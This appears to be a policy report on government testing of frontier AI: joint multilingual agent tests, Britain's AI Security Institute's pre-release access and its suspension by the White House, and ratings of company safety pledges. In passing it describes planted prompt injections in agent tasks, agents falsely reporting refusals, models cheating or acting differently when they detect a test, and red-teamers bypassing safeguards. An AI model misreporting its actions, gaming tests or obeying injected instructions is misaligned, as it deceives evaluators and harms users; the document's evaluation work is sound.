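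### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber-attacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up of Singapore's part. The members gathered 158 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight languages. They tested two models as agents, a larger closed-weight one and a smaller open-weight one, and used two others as graders.

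The tools were simulated, so an agent that sent someone's money away would do no harm. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly criminal. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to pass on private data. In a third group, the request was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

Grading an agent is harder than grading a reply because the evaluator has to read every step. An agent might carry out a fraud and then write that it has refused. The scoring rule also mixes safety with skill. On the risky but innocent requests, an agent fails if it gives away the password or if it cannot work the tools, so an incompetent but harmless agent can get the same score as a capable but careless one. Translation also became more complicated, since the members had to decide which parts of the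 tools' code to translate.

The automated graders did worse than in the previous exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of who did what in the joint tests, reports that they disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader. A coin toss would disagree with the humans half the time on a pass-or-fail question, so a grader at 41 per cent is not much better. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the exercise showed that evaluators still need people who read Telugu to grade agents working in it.

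### Who learned to test

Records compiled by Adan and colleagues suggest that testing skills spread through the network. Three institutes ran models in the pilot, four in the second exercise (Singapore, Britain, Japan and Australia) and six in the third (Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia and the EU's AI Office). The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This is good evidence that members practised testing, but weaker evidence that they built lasting capacity. The Americans ran models only in the pilot and did not take part in the third exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows that Australia drew on a national research agency, a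 university and three outside organisations, so some of the experience is in places that its government does not control.

Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya's institute annotated replies in the second exercise. In the third, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not give an institute the means to repeat it. They concede that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have preferred this division of labour, and that it is impossible to tell from public documents. The division matters for comparability because an institute has to be able to run a test to check another's result.

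### Whether developers took any notice

The institutes did not need a developer's permission for most of this work. The models in the pilot and the second exercise had public weights, as did one of the two agents in the third. The other agent had closed weights, but the institutes may not have needed special access to test it, because companies sell the use of such models online and an ordinary customer could give one simulated tools.

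Since the models in the first two exercises were already public, those tests could not have delayed their release. The members also warned that the second exercise's results did not indicate whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. Vij and colleagues did offer developers some lessons, such as to train and test with material written in each language rather than translated from English. Mistral and Google may have followed this advice. Neither of the members' first reports on the two exercises mentions a repair or a postponed release resulting from the tests, but both came out at the same time as the results, too early to record a response. Because Vij and colleagues withheld the models' identities, an outsider would also struggle to connect a later improvement with a particular finding.

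The joint testing exercises are valuable as evidence about which results a second institute can reproduce and why the others differ. They offer little evidence about what makes a developer change its plans.

### What the members agree on

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026. After the third, the members turned to writing down what they had learned. UK AISI published their points of agreement in February 2026, and NIST called the consensus "preliminary". There were eight:

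- evaluators should set a clear objective before they start;
- they should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- they should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and adjust the test accordingly;
- they should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
- they should report each evaluation separately;
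- non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings;
- evaluators should state how uncertain a result is and how far it applies outside the test;
- they should consider different languages and cultures.

The eight points are uncontroversial, and a developer could accept them all without changing how it tests. But several reflect what the members had learned from the joint tests. They had seen from the pilot's reading scores how far a model's best performance can be from its ordinary performance, and the teams had read transcripts together to find out why Singapore's arithmetic score was too low.

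The members could not agree on five other questions. One was whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. Another was how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer-service program with a model inside it, rather than the model alone. The other three were what to prioritize when resources are limited, what to publish, and how flexible a report template should be. In July, UK AISI pointed to papers in which individual members had offered answers. Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments and grading them with a mixture of rule-based, automated and human methods. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start with the decision their work will inform, run a cheap test, and investigate further only if that test finds something.

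### The 2026 guidance, step by step

The document the Network completed for its Seoul meeting in July 2026 is much more practical. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automated grading, for example to assess a new model's chemistry skills.

The evaluator starts with the purpose of the test, because comparing two models for a university differs from judging whether one could help a poisoner. The evaluator then defines exactly which ability is being tested, for example answering graduate-level questions about organic chemistry, and notes what the definition leaves out, such as laboratory skill.

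Then the evaluator chooses a benchmark and reads some of the questions to check that they measure that ability. If all good models score 98 per cent, the benchmark can't show which is better. If the questions have been on the internet for years, they may be in the model's training data.

The evaluator then prepares the test. NAAIMES wants graders to apply the same criteria to every model, but allows evaluators to prompt each model differently if the aim is to measure its best performance. To avoid tailoring the prompts to the questions that produce the final result, the evaluator divides the questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for refining the prompts, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. Nobody should look at the final set until the prompts have been refined. NAAIMES describes failure to keep the sets separate as one of the most common and consequential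 mistakes in this kind of work.

The split makes the final score less precise. If the benchmark has 400 questions and the evaluator reserves a quarter, the final score rests on 100. If a model gets 70 of them right, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 61 to 79. The evaluator could not confidently rank it below a model that scored 75. Running each question several times evens out the randomness in the model's replies but does not make up for having few questions. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each set matters more than its share of the benchmark.

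If a model does the grading, the evaluator should compare it with human verdicts on a representative sample. NAAIMES also mentions a way of correcting the grader, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the failure rate that the grader reports for all replies and adds the average difference between human and automated verdicts in the sample:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{grader's rate on all replies} + \text{average of (human} - \text{grader) in the sample}.$$

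Suppose a very large set of replies had the error rates that the Japanese institute found for Model 1, and humans checked 100 replies at random. The grader would mark about 10 per cent of the replies as failures, and the human checks would raise that estimate by about 10 points, to 20 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points. The 100 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of about 4 points, so the grader still reduces the uncertainty once someone has measured its bias. An evaluator would have to repeat the check for each language, because the grader's errors varied between languages.

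The evaluator then runs the test on a small scale to catch mistakes before running it in full. The records should include every input and output, the version of the model, the company that hosted it, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. The host matters because some hosts run a compressed version of a model that performs worse. NAAIMES also warns that models can cheat, for example by looking up answers online, and that they may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can look for replies in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how to measure that reliably.

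In the last step, the evaluator reports the result with its uncertainty, for example as a confidence interval. NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results. A government could follow every step, find that a model answers 70 per cent of the chemistry questions, and still have no guidance on whether that is dangerous.

The document also leaves out the methodological problems specific to agents, which the members planned to work on next, and the design of new benchmarks. It does not settle whether an evaluator with little money may run a cheaper version of a test. Because it allows evaluators to tailor prompts to a model, two competent institutes could follow it and still disagree, as the British and American teams did over reading, though they could find out why by comparing their records.

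### Measurement before rules

UK AISI argues that agreement among expert institutes on how to measure should make evaluations more comparable. The pilot suggests further that shared measurement has to come before any rule. A law might, for example, forbid the release of any model that scores above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. If scores varied as they did on the reading test, the American result of 82.7 would block the model, while the British 73.3 and the Singaporean 77.5 would allow its release. A developer would prefer the British method, and one that had broken a promise could cite whichever institute's results made it look compliant. Legislators who set such a limit before anyone had agreed on the prompts would in effect let whoever wrote the prompts decide which models could be released.

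This is a good argument against laws that set a numerical limit. It is weaker against a law that requires developers to keep test records or let an institute examine a model before release, because those duties don't depend on a score. They would also help with measurement. The three pilot teams found their errors because they could read each other's code and logs, and an institute needs the same access to a developer's code and logs to check its figures. The Network's members shared this access with each other while testing a model that anyone could download.

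Legislators can also set a method in law before scientists are satisfied with it, then revise it later. Waiting has a drawback, because the models keep changing. The members took 20 months to get from the pilot to guidance on automated tests of models answering questions, but by July 2026 the systems breaking into other people's computers were agents.

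## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing models with the developer's consent

Most of the models in the Network's joint tests were already public. Britain's institute also tests unreleased models, which no law requires the companies to hand over. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that no other country outside the United States could examine unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). If he is right, the institute is the best available example of what voluntary access can achieve.

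The institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers announced a new team on criminal misuse at the same time, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Two years later the institute had about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The article also reports that staff below senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year and that many turned down far more from AI companies. It gives the institute's government funding as £360 million, which presumably covers several years, because AP's comparison with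 the American institute implies about $80 million a year.

In July 2025 an MP asked about compulsory testing, and the technology minister, Feryal Clark, promised AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ten days later another MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In August 2026 the government had still neither committed to compulsory testing nor ruled it out, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

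### What evaluators receive and who hears the results

The institute gets models through voluntary agreements with the main developers. The safeguards on the models customers use include classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and replies. In 122 test runs in July 2026, the institute switched off the companies' cyber-attack classifiers to see what the models could do without them. Some of the agents then reached real systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have also provided internal tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. An evaluator who knows how a classifier works can start with its likely weak points.

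The companies do not tell evaluators how they trained their models, according to The Star, so evaluators can't check whether the training data included the test questions.

Time is the other constraint. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, the institute described three tiers of testing:

- Automated tests come first. They take a few days to run, and one to two weeks including checks and a report.
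- If the results are worrying, evaluators spend another one to two weeks tailoring prompts to the model, devising new attacks and bringing in some outside experts.
- For the most worrying models, they add several weeks of intensive expert testing. They may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

A developer that hands over a model three weeks before release therefore leaves time for perhaps the first two tiers. The third tier, which is meant for the models that most need it, would run past the release date.

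Evaluators share their findings with the developer and with Britain's national security agencies. The public learns much less, though the institute publishes some of its research and developers describe some of its tests in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The developer alone decides whether to release the model. Narayan, the minister, agreed with the MP Charlie Maynard that Britain could not stop a release. A release after testing does not mean that the institute has judged the model safe. The institute wrote in its early post that the science was too new for its tests to serve as certification.

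### From complaints to routine access

In spring 2024 Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test its next models before release. Anthropic had not yet done so either, and its co-founder Jack Clark said testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. The results the institute published that May came from models already on the market.

Access improved over the following months, partly through cooperation with the American institute. The two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. OpenAI and Anthropic then signed memorandums giving the American institute access to their models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. By the end of 2024 the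 two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American agreements probably made this easier, since companies could deal with both governments in one exercise.

Ministers told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute also had access to the next models in that line, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release in June (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

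Access to a model does not guarantee a thorough test. Maynard pointed out that the institute had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate them and offered the committee more detail. Both may have been right, since a week of automated tests is an evaluation, but a much less thorough one than the institute would do with two months.

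### The 32-step attack

One of the institute's best-known tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task, as even one would have, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent, so a second evaluator who got one success in ten, or six, would not contradict the first.

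Long attacks are also very sensitive to small changes in reliability. Suppose that every step must succeed and that each has the same independent chance $r$ of success. The chance of finishing is then $r^{32}$. (A real agent can retry a failed step, so this is a simplification.)

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98% | 52% |

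A model whose success rate on single steps rises from 90 to 96 per cent may look only slightly better on short tests, but it goes from almost never finishing the whole attack to finishing it nearly a third of the time. Evaluators who use only short tasks could miss the change. Like other practice systems, the simulated network can't show how the model would perform against active defenders.

The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The UK government quickly used them in an open letter to business leaders, warning that Mythos was much better at cyber-attacks than any model the institute had assessed before. The letter also gave the institute's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that rate, capabilities would increase eightfold in a year, rather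 than slightly less than threefold. A company could act on such a warning, for instance by repairing old software sooner, whatever Anthropic decided to do with the model.

### What developers did with the findings

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that attacks safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Drawing on a government report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that evaluators have identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

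Developers confirm part of this. OpenAI said it worked with the institute between May and August 2025 to test and improve safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic has also described working with the institute to strengthen safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. A company may enjoy the credit for cooperating with a government, but it has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, so the repairs are the best evidence that voluntary testing changes what developers do.

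Outsiders can check very little of the institute's testing. Anyone can attack the public version of a model and see whether its safeguards hold, but without knowing which attack the institute used, they can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness it exposed. The institute has good reason to keep its attacks secret. Parliament could examine the evidence in private, but Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to his committee's request to meet.

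Evaluators also need to retest a model after a repair, because the company may have blocked the exact prompts they reported but left similar ones working. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though the institute, according to Maynard, could not verify whether the safeguards worked in their final configuration.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of a British finding. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it cited its own fears about cyber-attacks and announced the decision before the institute published anything. The institute may have influenced that decision privately. The Star reports that evaluators have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, yet companies have kept releasing models. It may be that no current safeguard would withstand a determined expert, so holding back each model until its safeguards could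 do so would stop releases altogether. Whether to release models despite these gaps depends on how much risk is acceptable, which companies currently decide.

### The American block

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the British institute first. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

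On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

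Nobody has said publicly when the request began. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the reversal on 11 October. If the request was also the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

The American official said that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. That fits President Trump's executive order of early June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the order set up a voluntary preview of advanced models for the American government ahead of any "trusted partner". But the official's account doesn't fit the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested before the model's public release that September. OpenAI may have shared Astra before it received the request, or the Americans may have finished with the model early.

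Mythos 5.1 is the only model known to have been withheld from the institute. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro asked both companies whether they had withheld these models too, and neither replied before publication. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

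A request for the Americans to go first could leave British evaluators no time to test a model before its release. The June order asked companies to submit models 30 days before release, according to KEYT, an American television station. If the American review takes all 30 days, British evaluators get the model on the same day as everyone else.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

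Both explanations come from the British side. The White House gave no immediate explanation and may have had other reasons. It was becoming more active on safety in general, and two days before the reversal its new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of the American request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so British access to a Google model is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed. Narayan said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

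Anthropic faced no legal penalty in Britain for withholding Mythos 5.1 because it had broken no law. The institute could only ask for the model, and the British government could only lobby the US government. The institute's good relationship with Anthropic was not enough to secure access once the White House objected.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June the same administration had used legal powers against Anthropic. The company launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models for general use, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to act. The company took both models offline for everyone.

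The two sides disagree about the reasons. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to close a way around the models' safeguards and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been less than cooperative. A source told the news site Semafor that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that rival models also had the ability in question. It also reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days earlier.

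Britain asked for an exemption from the ban, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. In late June the US government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. The talks that followed were partly technical. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

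| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | British early access, September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Directive under export controls | Request |
| What Washington wanted | No use by foreign nationals | No sharing with the British institute before an American review |
| What Anthropic did | Took both models offline | Apparently complied, withholding Mythos 5.1 |
| What ended it | Weeks of talks between the company and the government | A reversal after British lobbying |

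The directive had legal force and changed a release within hours, which no British finding is known to have done. But the public had no technical report by which to judge whether the decision was right. If the Commerce Department's own agencies had approved Fable 5, either they had missed something important or the department overruled them for reasons it did not fully explain.

The September request worked without a legal order, probably in part because Anthropic had seen in June how quickly the government could shut down its main products. OpenAI had also limited its release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the administration's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*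 reported that a White House official still described companies' participation as "voluntary". American requests are as legally voluntary as British ones, but a company has much more to lose by refusing the White House.

### What consent buys

Narayan defends the voluntary system on the grounds that the institute's skill persuades companies to cooperate. He told MPs that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained early access by law. Britain had obtained it by building an organisation that companies found useful, he said, and he asked why anyone would replace a method that worked.

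Consent may also bring deeper access than a law would. Suppose a statute required developers to give the institute each new model for 14 days. A reluctant company could supply exactly that and refer any questions to its lawyers. A willing one might tell evaluators which classifier its engineers trusted least, or build them a tool to test it. If the institute could fine companies for what it found, they would have a strong reason not to disclose weaknesses they already suspected. The internal tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI provided are evidence for this argument, because they go well beyond access to a model.

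Comparisons between voluntary access and access required by law are still mostly hypothetical. If no country outside the United States has obtained early access by law, nobody knows how frank companies would be under such a law. Under voluntary access, testers have not been shown how companies train their models, and have often had too little time to test them properly. The institute also depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives it some reason to go easy on them in public, though its prompt and alarming report on Mythos suggests that it can resist this pressure.

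Parliament could also require a minimum period of access and leave the rest voluntary. A law might guarantee four weeks' access before a model goes on sale in Britain, but give the institute no power to fine a company or block a release. Companies would then risk little by being frank, and the institute would no longer have to negotiate for time. This would help most when a developer was simply in a hurry.

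A legal duty in Britain would help less against Washington. If the American government asked a company to withhold a model, the company could point to that duty. If it issued an export directive, as in June, the company would have to obey. Britain could then only block the model's sale, which would not get the institute a copy. Narayan made a related point about Chinese models that anyone can download, which Britain could not stop either. He concluded that the country should prepare its defences rather than rely on containing the models.

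Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it help British testing companies grow, set requirements for those that test AI in critical infrastructure, and research ways of verifying what AI agents have done. None of this needs the White House's permission, but when private testers examine a model only after release, the developer can't fix the flaws they find before the model is in use.

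## Company safety pledges and the evidence on whether they were kept

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised the White House that they would let outsiders attack their models. Britain did not have an institute to do this until several months later. Companies have since signed two more sets of pledges on frontier models, one at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and one at the White House on 29 September 2026.

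| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, then Apple in July 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main promises | Test models, secure them and report on them | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Set up internal controls and have them audited |
| Deadline | None | The Paris summit, February 2025 | None until December 2026 |
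| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor that the company hires |

In 2023 the companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into a scoring sheet. The companies promised to attack their own models and have outsiders do the same, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until laws covered the same issues.

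The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, which is a developer's policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it will respond when a model reaches them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risk below them. This is by far the strongest promise in the three pledges. But each company chooses its own thresholds and consults its home government only "as appropriate", so it can avoid ever having to stop by setting them high enough.

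In the 2026 accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. But it has no penalties and no agency supervises it, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it does not specify a single testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to stop training or to withhold a model.

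### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about three-quarters. Random answers with the same share of yeses would have matched about half the time, so the wording of the commitments left much open to interpretation. The team settled the remaining answers by discussion.

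The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple last with 4, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they received for agreeing to give the American institute access to their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. The commitment has three questions, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven earned none and no company earned all three, so the other five could have earned at most 10 points, or 21 per cent of the total.

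The companies' highest score was 92 per cent, for marking AI-made sound and images. This score is inflated because many of the companies got full marks for making no models that produce sound or images. The eight that do make such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

In this study, a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. On average, companies had publicly shown that they did about half of what they promised, though they may have done more.

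The study also did not measure what companies were doing before they signed, so a company that already did 20 of the 30 things in June 2023 and changed nothing would score 67 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed that September averaged 45, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Inflection AI signed with the first group and scored 37 per cent, which is consistent with this explanation because it shows that signing early did not by itself produce a high score.

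The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also concluded that companies had kept earlier pledges inconsistently. It relied on one study, presumably the one by Wang and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence. That study found that companies did best on marking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights.

### Rating the safety frameworks

The first part of the Seoul pledge is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. Twelve companies had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the texts for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It scored them from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

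The median company scored 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, one point ahead of OpenAI. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on plans to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, which looks worse after a year in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

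Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies wrote, not whether they kept their promises, against a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A company's score therefore doesn't depend on how careful its staff are or whether they follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that matched its best rival on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting what their rivals have already written.

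Other ratings rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while a project called AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. AI Lab Watch also counted what companies do outside their frameworks. In February 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog, graded companies that had signed safety pledges in Seoul. Its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

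METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared all twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul pledge's strongest clause, the promise to stop, covers both development and release, so only six of the pledge's 20 signatories had published a policy that matched it. METR counted Anthropic based on a version of its framework that the company replaced two months later.

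### Did the Seoul pledge make companies publish?

Three companies had published safety frameworks before the summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the pledge. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers were to publish a framework "unless they have already done so", so the deadline required no new document from these three.

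The table groups the 20 signatories by when they published, with the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave them.

| Framework | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| After Seoul, by the Paris summit | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16% (first as a draft), Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 16% |
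| Late | Nvidia 16% | 16% |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Missing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | – |

The last two groups come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM has summarised its existing rules on AI, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices. In an earlier version of the list, METR still counted Nvidia among the companies without a policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) had published a framework.

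The original 16 signatories are the best group for judging the pledge, because they had almost nine months' notice. Thirteen of them had no framework in May 2024. By the deadline, seven of the thirteen had published one, if xAI's draft counts, and six had not. Six of the seven (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI) published within two weeks of each other in February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. The deadline almost certainly affected when they published, since customer demand would hardly explain such close timing, and it probably affected whether some of them published at all.

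Companies that never signed provide a rough comparison. All twelve frameworks belong to signatories, while Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. This is weaker evidence than the timing, because a company willing to publish a framework is also more willing to sign a pledge to do so.

Some of the missing companies may have a partial excuse, because the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to write a framework about. That argument is less convincing for companies that joined late. The UK government added new signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. A comparison of the lists shows four newcomers, including 01.AI and Minimax. Both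 got credit for signing, but neither had published a framework by that December. Nobody could penalise them for this, though METR could list them as missing.

The three companies that wrote frameworks before the pledge score nearly twice as high on average as those that wrote them afterward. They may have cared more about safety, or had more time and money to revise. Three companies are too few to tell which, and one of them, Google DeepMind, scores below both G42 and Meta. Still, as with the 2023 commitments, the companies with the best scores tend to be those that needed the pledge least.

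### Customers, reputation and expected law

Customer demand explains some of what companies published. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since capabilities help sell the models. None of the companies got the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology. Customers had less reason to ask for a safety framework by the February deadline than for information about capabilities.

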